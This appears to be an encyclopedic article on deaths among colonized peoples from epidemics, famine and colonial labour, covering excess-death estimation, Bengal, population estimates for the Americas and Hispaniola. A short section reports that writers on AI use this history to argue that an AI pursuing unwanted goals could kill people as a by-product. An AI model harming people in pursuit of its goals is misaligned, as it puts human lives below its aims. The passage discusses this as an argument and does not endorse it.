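# Unintended mass death of colonized peoples through epidemics, famine and ecological disruption

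## What unintended mass death means and how it is counted

Between 1492 and 1943, colonized peoples in the Americas, the Pacific, Australia, Africa and India died in very large numbers from introduced diseases, famine, and the loss of the animals and land they depended on. Some of these deaths were killings. "Unintended mass death" refers to the deaths that followed from conduct with another purpose, such as trade, revenue or pasture.

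Colonists who hunted American Indians intended the deaths they caused. *Virgin Soils Revisited* (Jones, 2003) mentions this hunting alongside war. British officials kept exporting grain and collecting taxes through India's worst droughts, according to *On the mortality crises in India under British rule* (Sullivan and Hickel). They could see people starving, but their aim was revenue and trade. The crews who first carried Old World infections to the Caribbean after 1492 did not know that the people there had never been exposed to these diseases.

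### Intent, foreseeability, recklessness and indifference

To intend a death is to aim at it, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. A death is foreseeable if an actor knew, or could reasonably have known, that its conduct would cause it. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, similarly distinguishes a person whose "conscious object" is a result from one who is merely aware that the result is "practically certain". It also covers a person who "should be aware" of a grave risk but is not, so an official's failure to look for a risk does not make the resulting deaths unforeseeable.

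Recklessness means going ahead while aware of a serious and unjustified risk to others. Indifference means giving little or no weight to how one's actions affect others, which is different from wanting to harm them. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. A governor who takes a terrible risk and feels guilty about it is reckless but not indifferent. If a shipowner never thinks about the islanders, he is indifferent, but he may not be reckless because he may not have noticed the risk.

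None of these terms determines blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* points out that a foreseen harm is not excused merely because it was unintended. It also describes research by Joshua Knobe, which found that people more readily call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. Horror at a famine is therefore poor evidence of what officials wanted, and the case for intent has to rest on orders, letters and minutes.

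"The colonizer" was also seldom one actor. States, chartered companies, local officials, missionaries and settlers wanted different things and often worked against each other. In seventeenth-century New England, on Jones's account, colonists seized Indian land, their livestock overran Indian crops, and their ships brought rats, insects and crop blights. All of this reduced the food supply of communities that epidemics had already struck. Colonists took the land deliberately. Cattle owners probably wanted only grazing, though after the first ruined harvest they should have expected more damage, and presumably nobody meant to import the rats. One event can therefore fall under several headings, and a single label for New England would be wrong about many of the people involved.

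### Excess deaths and the choice of a normal rate

Demographers estimate the toll of a crisis as excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in the same place and period without the crisis. Counting everyone who died would overstate the toll, because people die in ordinary years too. For each year, demographers subtract the normal death rate from the crisis death rate and multiply the difference by the population. They then add up the yearly results.

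In a hypothetical district of one million people, 40 of every 1,000 die in a normal year, or 40,000 people. If an epidemic doubles the death rate for one year, 80,000 people die, and 40,000 of those deaths are excess deaths. A second district has the same population and normal death rate. It has no single catastrophe, but its death rate stays at 44 per 1,000 for ten years. If its population holds steady, it also has 40,000 excess deaths over the decade.

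The normal death rate is the weak part of the estimate because nobody can observe how many people would have died without the crisis. Researchers have to choose a rate, and their choice matters far more in the second district than in the first.

| Normal rate assumed (deaths per 1,000 a year) | Excess deaths: one year at 80 per 1,000 | Excess deaths: ten years at 44 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
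| 35 | 45,000 | 90,000 |
| 30 | 50,000 | 140,000 |

The Bengal famine of 1943–44 resembles the first district. The economist Amartya Sen estimated that about three million people died, largely from figures for West Bengal, which was only part of the province. *Demographic Responses to Famines in South Asia* (Dyson 1993) reports the result of applying Sen's method to the registration records for all of undivided Bengal. Registrars recorded about 1.91 million deaths in 1943 and 1.73 million in 1944. The average for 1941 and 1942, taken as the normal level, was roughly 1.20 million a year. Measured against that, the registered excess for 1943 to 1945 is 1.26 million. Registrars missed many deaths, so the method multiplies this by 1.51, which gives 1.91 million. Using 1942 alone as the normal year gives 1.82 million, and allowing for the decline in the death rate before the famine gives 2.1 million.

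The choice of baseline changes the Bengal total by less than 300,000. Correcting for unregistered deaths raises it by more than twice that amount, and using province-wide records instead of partial ones lowers it by about a million. The total also depends on when the count ends. Sen believed that mortality stayed high for many years after the famine, whereas Dyson finds that the death rate was back within its usual range by 1945, and registered deaths in 1946 were below the pre-famine average.

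Estimates of excess deaths in India as a whole between 1881 and 1920 depend almost entirely on the baseline, the death rate taken as normal. Al Jazeera's *How British colonialism killed 100 million Indians in 40 years*, a summary by Sullivan and Hickel of their own research, gives a death rate of 37.2 per 1,000 in the 1880s and 44.2 in the 1910s. Using the 1880s as the baseline, they estimate about 50 million excess deaths. Their full range is 50 to 165 million, and all of the variation comes from different assumptions about normal mortality. Robust Indian data begin only in the 1880s, when much of the country had been under British rule for generations. If colonial rule had already raised the death rate by then, the lower figure is too low. But a lower baseline has to come from sources other than Indian records of the time, and it risks counting ordinary deaths in a poor country full of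 malaria and cholera as crisis deaths.

Sullivan and Hickel argue a case against British rule. Their critic, the economic historian Tirthankar Roy, disputes the cause of the deaths but not their count. He appears to attribute the deaths to the monsoon patterns of the Deccan, the plateau of southern India. This disagreement is possible because excess deaths measure how many more people died, not why they died. For example, the total for 1881 to 1920 includes deaths from the 1918 influenza, which also struck many countries that Britain did not govern. Sullivan and Hickel, however, cite the historian Mike Davis for the view that British grain requisitions had left Indians too malnourished to survive it.

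For most of the earlier cases nobody registered deaths, so historians work backwards from estimates of population. Population decline is not the same as excess deaths, and an estimate that a people fell from ten million to one million does not mean that there were nine million excess deaths. A population that declines by 2.3 per cent a year shrinks by 90 per cent in a century, and Jones notes that a fairly subtle imbalance between births and deaths could produce such a loss with no single great die-off, although some places clearly did collapse suddenly. Part of the decline also comes from children who were never conceived. In the Indian famines that Dyson studied, conceptions dropped almost as soon as food prices rose, many months before deaths rose.

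### Why the causes are hard to separate

In January 1911 a steamer with a case of measles aboard called at Rotuma, a small island near Fiji, while the island's medical officer was on leave. *A Recent Epidemic of Measles at Rotuma* (1913) gives the population as 1,973 and the deaths during the epidemic as 489. The island's Commissioner attributed 326 of them to measles, but most of those patients also had a severe inflammation of the bowel, probably bacterial, and others had tuberculosis or pneumonia or had recently given birth. The number of deaths counted as measles therefore depends partly on how the cause of death is recorded for such patients.

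Hunger complicates matters further because malnutrition weakens resistance to infection and infection worsens malnutrition. Walson and Berkley (2018), in *The impact of malnutrition on childhood infections*, trace the idea of this "vicious cycle" to a 1968 monograph by the nutritionist Nevin Scrimshaw. Infection reduces appetite, hinders the gut from absorbing nutrients and raises the body's need for them, and the resulting malnutrition makes another infection more likely. In a study that followed 1,146 children admitted to hospital with diarrhoea in western Kenya, the severely malnourished were four times as likely to die as the better nourished. *Undernutrition, Host Immunity and Vulnerability to Infection Among Young Children* (Gwela, Mupere and colleagues, 2019) lists measles, diarrhoea and pneumonia among the infections from which undernourished children more often die. Because these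 findings come from modern children, many with some access to a hospital, they establish the direction of the effect in earlier centuries but not its size.

Nutritional deficiency and infection do not always make each other worse. *The role of nutrition in integrated programs to control neglected tropical diseases* summarizes Scrimshaw and his colleagues' review of 482 papers on the subject. The two made each other worse in 67 per cent of the studies, worked against each other in 19 per cent and showed no interaction in 13 per cent.

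In India's Central Provinces, a region of about nine million people, the monsoon failed in 1896 and again in 1899. Food prices rose sharply both times, but the death rate stayed relatively low for months because drought suppresses malaria. Deaths peaked about a year after the price rises, in September 1897 and August 1900, when the rains had returned and brought malaria to an exhausted population. Dyson finds little evidence that starvation by itself raised death rates above normal. In parts of Bombay Presidency in 1905–06, farm output fell to about a quarter of its usual level, but the death rate also fell, perhaps because hot, dry weather killed the fleas that carry plague and because relief arrived early. Hunger was still harmful, but most of the people who died in a famine died of a disease, so the words "famine" and "epidemic" often describe the same deaths.

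Migration also links famine to epidemic disease. Hungry people leave home to look for work or food and crowd together where they hope to find it. Dyson thinks this helped cholera spread early in Indian famines. Migrants returning home at the end of a famine may have carried new strains of malaria with them.

Disease can also cause hunger. In a virgin-soil epidemic, an outbreak in a population where no one alive has been exposed to the disease before, nearly everyone is susceptible and a whole village may fall ill within the same two weeks. Few people are then well enough to carry water, nurse the sick or tend the crops. Jones cites the historian William Cronon on New England communities that missed the corn planting or the autumn hunt because of illness and were weaker when the next infection arrived.

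A few recent contacts in the Amazon basin help to show how much of the mortality comes from the germ and how much from the collapse of care. *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia* includes observations by one of its researchers, who was present within weeks of several first peaceful contacts. He reports that deaths fell to near zero where a team stayed on site, gave medical treatment around the clock and supplied food. Among a band of 25 Ache in Paraguay in 1978, one person died. Missionaries looked after the Yora of Peru well for up to six months, but when they went on leave, dozens of people died within a few weeks. These are small groups and one man's observations, and the treatment included antibiotics, which did not exist in the sixteenth century. Still, they are evidence against the idea that a new disease has the same death rate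 everywhere. Jones reaches a similar view from the historical record, but concedes that nobody can now apportion the deaths between inherited vulnerability, lack of earlier exposure, and the conditions that colonization imposed.

### The claim about by-products

Writers on AI cite this history because it appears to show powerful actors destroying weaker peoples whom they did not particularly hate. They argue that an AI system pursuing goals its makers did not want might similarly kill people as a side effect of getting what it needs. Their use of the colonial record assumes that the by-products of colonial expansion killed far more people than deliberate killing did, a claim that can be checked against the cases.

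Jones thinks infectious disease must be given the dominant role in the Americas, which supports the claim, and he quotes Jared Diamond, who wrote *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, as saying that germs alone caused most of the deaths. But he disagrees with Diamond that differences in immunity made the outcome inevitable. He also holds that epidemics "did not monopolize the mortality", since colonists killed countless people through war, starvation and neglect. Some deaths are also hard to classify as intended or unintended. Smallpox broke out in Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, while Hernán Cortés was besieging it, and Jones suggests that the city might have withstood the disease better at another time. The Spaniards planned the siege but not the epidemic, so a death from smallpox inside the walls could arguably be counted either way.

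## The Americas after 1492: how many people died

To compare unintended deaths from colonization with deliberate killing, historians need a death toll, and for the Americas any estimate depends on how many people lived there in 1492. Nobody counted them at the time, and the first comprehensive census of central Mexico dates from 1568, almost fifty years after Cortés landed and after two of the century's three great epidemics.

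Estimates of the hemisphere's population in 1492 range from about 8 million to more than 100 million. In the 1930s the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber put it at about 8.4 million, and the philologist Ángel Rosenblat later estimated about 13 million. In 1966 the anthropologist Henry Dobyns, who thought that some 95 per cent of the people had died, gave a figure as high as 112 million. The geographer William Denevan reviewed the regional evidence in 1992 and estimated 54 million. In *Numbers from Nowhere* (1998), the historian David Henige attacked scholars who made high estimates for trusting the round figures in Spanish chronicles, and he argued that the surviving evidence cannot support any total.

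*Epidemias, población y tributo en Nueva España en el siglo XVI* (Calderón Fernández and Sánchez Santiró, 2023) describes population estimates as high in the 1920s, low in the following decades and high again in the 1960s. Book and Sword's *The Population of the Americas in 1492 is Disputed* (2025) quotes a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who accepted one million people north of the Rio Grande and dismissed a rival figure of 20 million as a "trial balloon".

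### Working backwards from later evidence

Scholars who gave low estimates, such as Kroeber and Rosenblat, took early colonial counts as a fair guide to the population before contact. In *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying* (2019), Koch, Brierley and colleagues consider these estimates very low because the colonial counts left out people who died before counting began.

Dobyns corrected for those deaths with a depopulation ratio, which is the number of people alive at contact for each person alive at the nadir (the population's lowest point before it starts to grow again). For Central America he took a nadir of 540,000 people in 1650 and multiplied it by 20 and by 25, which gave a range of 10.8 to 13.5 million. Rosenblat, extrapolating from census data, had estimated 0.8 million. Dobyns borrowed his ratio from Mexico, where the records are better, so his result depends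 on the assumption that Central America suffered equally. A ratio of 20 to 1 is also equivalent to a 95 per cent loss, so using it means assuming the scale of the disaster, and the result cannot then be evidence of that scale.

Archaeologists estimate population from houses, settlements, pottery and, in Amazonia, patches of dark soil that farmers enriched over generations. They have to judge how many of the houses people lived in at the same time, and they often apply the population density of one well-studied district to others with a similar environment. Radiocarbon dates help show when the population changed. If far more dated remains come from one century than from the next, the population probably shrank, but the dates don't show how many people there were.

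Other researchers estimate how many people the land could have fed, for example by dividing the area available for maize in a valley by the area each family needed. This gives a maximum, and the actual population may have been well below it. Dobyns used this kind of reasoning to estimate that 18 million people lived in what are now the United States and Canada, whereas more recent researchers who interpolated between archaeological sites estimated 2.8 to 5.7 million. Calderón Fernández and Sánchez Santiró object that a population could approach such a maximum only if it had almost no disease, and Indigenous records describe sickness and famine well before the Spaniards came.

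### Central Mexico: turning tribute into people

Central Mexico was the most populous part of Mexico and accounts for a large share of any total for the hemisphere. The best-known estimate, about 25 million people in 1519, comes from the physiologist Sherburne Cook and the historian Woodrow Borah, who worked mainly from tribute lists. The Aztecs and their allies had demanded maize, cotton cloth and labour from conquered towns, and the Spaniards at first continued much the same system. The lists record what each town owed, but before the 1560s they rarely give the number of people who paid it.

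Cook and Borah therefore put a money value on the goods and divided it by their estimate of what a typical household owed, which gave the number of households. They then multiplied that number by the size of a household and added the people who paid no tribute. The table applies these steps to an imaginary province.

| Step (invented figures) | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the town lists, in reales a year | 150,000 | 200,000 | 250,000 |
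| Tribute owed by one household, in reales | 12 | 8 | 5 |
| Households paying tribute | 12,500 | 25,000 | 50,000 |
| People per household | 3.6 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| Share of the population in those households | 90% | 75% | 60% |
| Estimated population | 50,000 | 150,000 | 450,000 |

Every assumption in the table is within 50 percent of its middle value, yet the highest answer is nine times the lowest because the errors multiply. Rudolph Zambardino made the same point about Cook and Borah's real figures in 1980 by attaching a plausible range to every step of their calculation and carrying the ranges through to the end. He obtained 2.2 to 28 million people for 1519 and 2.7 to 35 million for 1532.

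The evidence behind the individual steps is thin. Cook and Borah found 272 maize prices for 1525 to 1586, but 203 of them date from 1568 to 1573, and they had none for 28 years. Even in 1569, the best documented year, the price varied at least fourfold between towns. They called one of their figures for the size of a piece of tribute cloth a "straight guess". Their estimates of tribute per person around 1548 ranged from 2.01 reales in Tula to 63.20 in Cuautepec. Calderón Fernández and Sánchez Santiró reject the figures for 1519 and 1532 outright and consider it meaningless even to take the middle of Zambardino's range. They doubt that tribute had ever tracked population closely, since the Aztecs had set a province's burden partly by how hard it had resisted conquest and what its land produced.

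That seems right about the middle of the range, but the ends are less believable. Almost everyone, including Zambardino, accepts Cook and Borah's figure of about 2.65 million for 1568, which rests on counts of tribute payers. The bottom of the range, 2.2 million in 1519, would therefore mean that central Mexico's population had grown through two severe epidemics. The top is also suspect, because nearly every assumption would have to err in the same direction to reach it, and Cook and Borah's estimate for 1519 lies close to it.

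Several scholars' estimates fall in between. According to *Indian Population Patterns in Colonial Spanish America*, Zambardino and the archaeologist William Sanders would cut the Cook and Borah figure by more than half. *Rebecca Storey discusses the population of Mesoamerica* describes a computer simulation of the epidemics in the Basin of Mexico, run many times with different death rates and checked against the historical data. The simulation gave 1.5 million people for the basin and 16 million for all of Mexico, though the larger figure extends the result from one valley to the whole country. If the population of central Mexico fell to 2.65 million in half a century, the loss would be 47 per cent from a starting population of 5 million, or 89 per cent from 25 million.

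In 1942 the art historian George Kubler compared 156 encomiendas, grants that gave a Spaniard the tribute of particular Indian towns, at three dates between 1545 and 1597, rather than estimating total populations. He used chronicles to fill in the earlier years and estimated that the population fell by around 60 per cent between 1520 and 1595, with sharp drops in the great epidemics and partial recoveries after the first two. Comparing the same places over time removes many of the errors in the tribute method. But his records begin a generation after the first smallpox epidemic, so his estimates for the earlier, worst-documented years are partly guesswork.

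### The estimate of 60 million

Koch and colleagues, British geographers, tried to use all the published work. They collected 119 estimates for seven regions without judging which were better.

| Region | Published range (millions) | Where many or recent estimates fall (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Caribbean | 0.06–8 | 0.3–0.5 |
| Mexico | under 3 to over 52 | about 20 |
| Central America | 0.8–13.5 | 4.75–6 |
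| Inca territory | 4.1–43.8 | about 20 |
| Amazonia | 1–20 | 8–20 |
| United States and Canada | 0.9–18 | 2.8–5.7 |
| Rest of the Americas | 1.2–3.1 | (few estimates) |

They then added up every possible combination of one estimate per region. The median total was 60.5 million, and the middle half of the totals lay between 44.8 and 78.2 million. A second statistical method gave a median of 64.1 million.

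This range measures how much scholars disagree, but doesn't account for errors they might all share. Dobyns's estimates count as much as anyone else's, as do the tribute figures that Calderón Fernández and Sánchez Santiró reject. The 119 estimates are also not independent, because later authors often built on earlier ones. The result is a fair summary of the literature, and it is unsurprisingly close to Denevan's 54 million, since he used much of the same literature.

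Koch and colleagues found only seven regional estimates of the population after the epidemics, too few to apply the same method. They instead used 6 million, the median of five published figures for the hemisphere in 1600. Subtracting this from the 1492 population of 60.5 million gives a loss of 54.5 million people, or 90 per cent, with a middle range of 87 to 92 per cent. The range is narrow because they varied only the 1492 population. Published figures for the century after 1600 go up to 14.4 million, which would reduce the loss to 76 per cent. Koch and colleagues write that 54.5 million people died, but the figure is a fall in population, not a count of excess deaths.

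A loss of 90 per cent is far greater than that of the Black Death, which killed 30 to 50 per cent of Europeans. Koch and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of diseases. At least eight major ones reached the Americas, and if each killed 30 per cent of the people still alive, about 6 per cent would remain. This arithmetic shows that such a loss was possible, but it assumes that every disease reached everyone and that the population never recovered between epidemics, and Kubler's records from Mexico point to some recovery. Robert McCaa, in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe*, doubts that anyone can establish precise smallpox death rates for the period, but he is confident that the disease hit Mexico several times harder than Europe.

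### Did regrowing forest lower carbon dioxide?

Air bubbles in Antarctic ice show that atmospheric carbon dioxide fell by 7 to 10 parts per million (ppm) between about 1520 and 1610. Koch and colleagues argue that forest growing over abandoned fields caused roughly half of this fall. If they are right, the ice is evidence, independent of Spanish documents, that a very large farming population disappeared.

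They estimate that each person had used about 1.04 hectares of land, so the population decline left 55.8 million hectares untended, around 1 per cent of the land area of the Americas. Over the next century the returning vegetation and its soils would have taken up 7.4 billion tonnes of carbon, with a middle range of 4.9 to 10.8 billion. This would have lowered atmospheric carbon dioxide by 3.5 ppm, at 2.12 billion tonnes of carbon per ppm. Allowing for land clearance elsewhere and for the response of plants to a cooler climate raises the estimate to about 5 ppm, or 47 to 67 per cent of the observed change. In an article for general readers, Koch, Brierley and colleagues compare this with about three years of present-day fossil fuel emissions.

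The land needed per person is the least certain figure in this series of estimates. Published values for the Americas range from 0.18 to 6.25 hectares. Local evidence of regrowth is also mixed. Koch and colleagues examined 24 records of charcoal from lake and bog sediments, where a drop in burning might mark the end of farming. They linked a drop to population loss in six records and found no clear trend in twelve.

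In *Widespread reforestation before European influence on Amazonia* (2021), Bush, Nascimento and colleagues tested whether forest regrew after European contact in Amazonia, where regrowth could have stored the most carbon. If farmers had disappeared, pollen in lake mud should change from grasses, weeds and crops to trees between 1550 and 1750, with a burst of *Cecropia*, a fast-growing tree that colonizes abandoned fields. Across 39 lakes, forest pollen rose in about as many places as it fell in that period. At the lakes with the most detailed records, *Cecropia* was below its long-term average. Most of the regrowth had begun 300 to 600 years before Europeans arrived, perhaps because of climate, war or earlier epidemics.

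Only nine of the lakes had at least ten pollen samples from the last thousand years, and the study leaves out Mexico and most of the Andes, where Koch and colleagues found their clearest signs of abandonment. Bush and colleagues accept that the deaths occurred and cite a loss of 90 to 95 per cent in Amazonia. But their finding weakens the higher Amazonian population estimates. Some of these depend on the extent of dark soils, and if people had left many such sites centuries earlier, we cannot use the soils to work out how many lived there in 1492.

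The sharp low point in CO2 around 1610 appears in only one ice core, from Law Dome in Antarctica. King, Bauska and colleagues (2024), in *Reconciling ice core CO2 and land-use change following New World-Old World contact*, measured a new core from Skytrain Ice Rise and found a gentler decline, in line with a third core from West Antarctica. Gas mixes more in the snow at these two sites before the bubbles close, which could have erased the dip. To test this, the researchers blurred the Law Dome record by the amount expected at each site, and the dip was still visible. They conclude that the dip probably comes from a few faulty Law Dome values.

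That removes the sharp drop but leaves a gradual fall of about 0.5 ppm a decade from 1516 to 1670. King and colleagues find that this slower fall fits computer models in which people abandoned very large areas of land in the Americas. Those models assume that each person used about 7 hectares, and models that assume half a hectare fail to reproduce the fall. Koch's estimate is much closer to half a hectare. He and his colleagues calculate that regrowth took up an average of 0.74 billion tonnes of carbon a decade, less than a third of the 2.6 billion that King and colleagues infer from the ice. A series of cold spells beginning in the 1300s may account for some of the difference.

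Both groups of models use similar population losses and differ mainly in how much land each person farmed. The ice is therefore consistent with a population of 60 million, but also with a much smaller one in which each person cleared more land.

### Comparison with direct killing

Sixteenth-century sources do not provide a reliable count of the people conquerors killed in battles and massacres. Calderón Fernández and Sánchez Santiró do not treat the chroniclers' military figures, which often had a rhetorical or biblical purpose, as statistical evidence.

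Better numbers exist for the United States in the nineteenth century. In 1894 the federal census office estimated that wars with the United States had killed about 30,000 Indians, and suggested adding 50 per cent for unrecorded deaths. In *An American Genocide* (2016), the historian Benjamin Madley counted between 9,492 and 16,094 California Indians killed by non-Indians from 1846 to 1873, and he thinks the true number was probably higher. Over the same years the Indian population of California fell from perhaps 150,000 to 30,000. The state paid militias to hunt Indians, but the killings Madley counted equal 8 to 13 per cent of that fall.

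California in the gold rush is a poor guide to Mexico or Peru three centuries earlier, but an assumed number of killings can be compared with estimates of the total loss. If conquerors directly killed one million people across the Americas between 1492 and 1600, those killings would make up about 2 per cent of Koch's estimated loss of 54.5 million. Rosenblat's estimate of the 1492 population implies a loss of about 7 million, assuming 6 million people were alive in 1600, and the killings would be 14 per cent of that. Kroeber's implies a loss of only 2.4 million, and the share would be 42 per cent. The claim that direct killing caused a small part of the loss therefore holds on the middle and high estimates but is doubtful on the very lowest, which few specialists now defend.

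The remaining deaths were not necessarily unintended. Koch and colleagues obtained their total by subtraction, so it includes every cause of death. Citing earlier research, they attribute most of it to epidemics, and they also name war, slavery and famine as causes. A headline from The World, which says that colonization "killed 10 percent of world population", does not distinguish among these causes. Subtracting the violent deaths still leaves both people whom overseers worked to death and people who caught smallpox from a neighbour and had never seen a Spaniard. A count of violent deaths also understates how many people the wars killed, because it leaves out those whom war exposed to disease or hunger, such as farmers who fled their fields.

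## Hispaniola, central Mexico and New Mexico: how disease and colonial rule killed together

Most historians accept that introduced diseases killed more American Indians than anything else. They disagree about why the diseases were so deadly and why many populations kept shrinking for a century afterwards. If people died because they had never been exposed to the germs before, the deaths were close to an accident of contact. But if they died because colonists had left them hungry, exhausted and uprooted, colonial rule helped to kill them even where a germ was the immediate cause.

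Hispaniola, central Mexico and the Jemez country of New Mexico are useful for comparing these explanations because the order in which epidemics and forced labour arrived, and how severely each affected people, varied from place to place.

### Crosby's virgin-soil theory

The historian Alfred Crosby set out the theory of virgin-soil epidemics in a 1976 article. His 1972 book, *The Columbian Exchange*, gave the usual name to the movement of plants, animals and germs between the hemispheres after 1492. The germs travelled mostly to the Americas. According to Jones, people there seem to have had no smallpox, measles, influenza, plague, typhus, cholera, whooping cough or malaria before Columbus, though they did have tuberculosis and pneumonia. Syphilis probably went in the other direction, with Columbus's returning crews. *Ancient viral genomes reveal introduction of human pathogenic viruses into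 Mexico* links some of the new diseases to the slave trade from Africa, so not all of them came from Europe.

In early modern Europe smallpox and measles were always circulating, and most people caught them as children, when both diseases tend to be milder. Babies had some antibodies from their mothers. Survivors became immune, so parents who had already had the disease could nurse a sick child.

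None of this protection exists where a disease is new. Adults catch it as well as children, and they die of it more often than school-age children do. Whole villages fall ill together, so nursing and farming break down, which causes more deaths.

The theory does not require inherited weakness. Smallpox returned to Iceland in 1707 after a long absence and killed about 18,000 of the island's 50,000 people in a single year. Icelanders were Europeans, but their population was too small to keep smallpox circulating, so a generation had grown up without being exposed to it.

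### What the critics dispute

Crosby himself doubted that American Indians were born more vulnerable, and he listed hunger and social chaos among the causes of death. Jones complains that later writers reduced his account to the claim that Indians had "no immunity". The phrase might mean that they lacked protective genes, that they had not had the diseases as children, or that colonization had damaged their health.

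The evidence that Europeans had protective genes is weak. Smallpox and measles probably reached Europe only in the second or third century AD, which left little time for resistance to evolve, and researchers have found no racial difference in susceptibility to smallpox. When the geneticist James Neel studied a measles outbreak among the Yanomami of Venezuela and Brazil in 1968, he found many deaths but no evidence of innate susceptibility. The immunologist Francis Black later found that isolated Amazonian peoples respond normally to vaccines. He suggested that they were vulnerable because they were genetically similar, so a virus that had adapted to one person's defences was already adapted to the neighbours'. Jones considers this plausible but speculative as an explanation of the historical epidemics.

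Lack of childhood exposure clearly mattered for smallpox and measles. It explains less about pneumonia and diarrhoea, which may have caused many of the deaths, because most infections that lead to these illnesses give little lasting immunity, even to people who had them as children.

Living conditions could make the same diseases very deadly for people of Old World descent too. Smallpox killed nearly 40 per cent of the Union soldiers who caught it in the American Civil War. Measles killed more than 20 per cent of infected soldiers in that war, and 40 per cent during the siege of Paris in 1870–71.

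Jones relies most on how much the losses varied. On the coast of Peru, the population before contact was 58 times the later population, but in the highlands it was only 3.4 times. In the highland region of Huamanga, a high birth rate, remote settlements and shrewd politics helped limit the loss to 20 per cent between 1532 and 1570. The historian Noble David Cook had argued in *Born to Die* (1998) that the type of colonial regime seemed to make no difference, and Jones thinks these figures refute him. *Beyond Germs* (2015), a collection edited by Catherine Cameron, Paul Kelton and Alan Swedlund, makes a similar case for North America. It stresses war, slave raiding, displacement and hunger as reasons both why outbreaks killed so many people and why populations failed to recover.

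But some of this variation may have little to do with colonial rule. The heaviest losses in Peru were in the hot lowlands, where malaria spreads more easily than in the mountains, whatever the labour policy. Even a ratio of 3.4 to 1 is a loss of about 70 per cent, and differences between regions cannot explain why losses were so high in so many of them.

### Why births between epidemics matter

A population that loses a third of its people has to grow by half to return to its former size. If the next epidemic comes 25 years later, the population needs to grow by about 1.6 per cent a year to recover in time. The table follows an imaginary population of 1,000 that loses a third of its people to an epidemic at the start and again every 25 years. It gives the number alive just before the next epidemic.

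| Yearly change between epidemics | After 25 years | After 50 years | After 75 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows by 1.6% | 991 | 983 | 974 | 966 |
| Grows by 0.8% | 814 | 662 | 539 | 438 |
| No change | 667 | 444 | 296 | 198 |
| Shrinks by 1% | 519 | 269 | 139 | 72 |

The epidemics are equally severe in every row, but after a century one population has almost fully recovered and another has lost 93 per cent of its people. Growth of 1.6 per cent a year is fast for a society without modern medicine, so many peoples would have recovered only partly even if colonists had left them alone. But anything that pushed births below deaths from other causes could turn survivable epidemics into a collapse. Forced labour could do this by keeping couples apart, and hunger could do it by reducing fertility and killing infants.

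A single disease could not kill a third of the population every few years, because the survivors are immune. In *Las múltiples causas de la catástrofe*, the Italian demographer Massimo Livi Bacci (2003) supposes that smallpox infects all 1,000 people in a population and kills half of them. When it returns ten years later, only children born since the first epidemic can catch it, and he assumes they are a third of the population. Half of these children die, leaving 417 people. After six epidemics in fifty years, 202 people remain, or 415 if smallpox kills 30 per cent of those infected instead of half.

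Livi Bacci thinks even these losses are exaggerated, because smallpox is unlikely to reach every person in a large territory and the most vulnerable die in the early outbreaks. A loss of 90 per cent in half a century is therefore hard to explain by smallpox alone. The explanation would also need other diseases, too few births to replace the dead, or both.

### Hispaniola: collapse before the first recorded smallpox

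In 1493 Columbus returned to Hispaniola, the island that Haiti and the Dominican Republic now share, with 17 ships and about 1,500 people. Modern estimates of its Taíno population at contact range from 60,000 to 8 million. Livi Bacci thinks 200,000 to 300,000 is most likely, based on several kinds of evidence. One is a 1514 register that lists 362 caciques, or chiefs. The position was hereditary, so he assumes there were about as many villages twenty years earlier, each with a few hundred people.

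About 60,000 Taíno were left in 1508, according to the friar Bartolomé de las Casas. Colonial officials counted fewer than 34,000 in 1510 and about 26,000 in 1514. The island's first recorded smallpox epidemic began in 1518 and left a few thousand. If Livi Bacci's estimate for 1492 is right, roughly nine-tenths of the population had gone before that epidemic began. The official counts, which do not depend on any estimate for 1492, imply that the population fell by about 6 per cent a year between 1510 and 1514, when no epidemic was recorded.

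The Spaniards wanted gold and Taíno labour to dig it. Columbus and his brother Bartolomé demanded a tribute in gold in 1495–96. Later governors used the encomienda, which on Hispaniola assigned Taíno to favoured colonists as forced labourers. About a third of able-bodied men worked in the mines for up to ten months a year, short of food and far from their families. Because governors periodically redistributed the workers, colonists who might soon lose them had little reason to spare them, and many drove them as hard as they could. Some Taíno fled to the mountains, where food was scarce, and others killed themselves or died in revolts.

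Livi Bacci uses a simple model to estimate the burden on the food supply. He supposes that 150,000 Taíno were alive in 1502, that each family grew little more than it ate, and that 3,000 Spaniards each consumed three times as much as a Taíno. The settlers then needed 9,000 rations. Another 12,000 men were digging gold and grew nothing, so other people had to feed them as well. If the miners and the farmers who supplied them and the settlers still ate normally, everyone else would be short of 21,000 rations, or about 18 per cent of their food. (Livi Bacci himself gives 36 per cent, but his formula counts as losses both the food these farmers handed over and the food they ate.)

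A permanent cut of 18 per cent would have been dangerous for people who stored little. If the island had ten times as many people, the same demands would have taken less than 2 per cent. The dispute over population therefore affects how historians explain the deaths. A historian who believes that millions of people lived on Hispaniola almost has to blame epidemics, because a few thousand Spaniards could not have starved or overworked so many so quickly.

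The 1514 register suggests that the Taíno were no longer replacing themselves. Cook (2002), in *Sickness, Starvation, and Death in Early Hispaniola*, reports that it lists 25,303 people, only 1,592 of them young children. Livi Bacci estimates that about 10 per cent of those listed were under 14, whereas his smallpox model assumes that children under ten make up a third of a population. Many infants had presumably died, but the Taíno were also conceiving many fewer children. In two of the colony's towns there were only about eight Taíno women for every ten men, probably because Spaniards had taken women as concubines. The children of these unions were usually not counted as Taíno, so some of the recorded decline was not due to deaths.

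In *The Other Slavery* (2016), the historian Andrés Reséndez argues that slavery, overwork and famine killed more people in the Caribbean before 1550 than disease did. Many Spaniards who saw the decline also blamed the gold mines and the encomienda. Livi Bacci's article *The Depopulation of Hispanic America after the Conquest* (2006) finds that conquerors, officials and missionaries elsewhere in Spanish America blamed forced labour, dislocation and war as well as disease.

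The colonists needed Taíno workers and do not appear to have wanted the Taíno to die out. In 1517, friars held an inquiry for the Crown into how to preserve those who remained. By then, colonists had seen the population fall for two decades and had begun importing captives from other islands to replace the dead. The deaths were unintended in the sense that nobody gained from them, but mine operators could have foreseen them.

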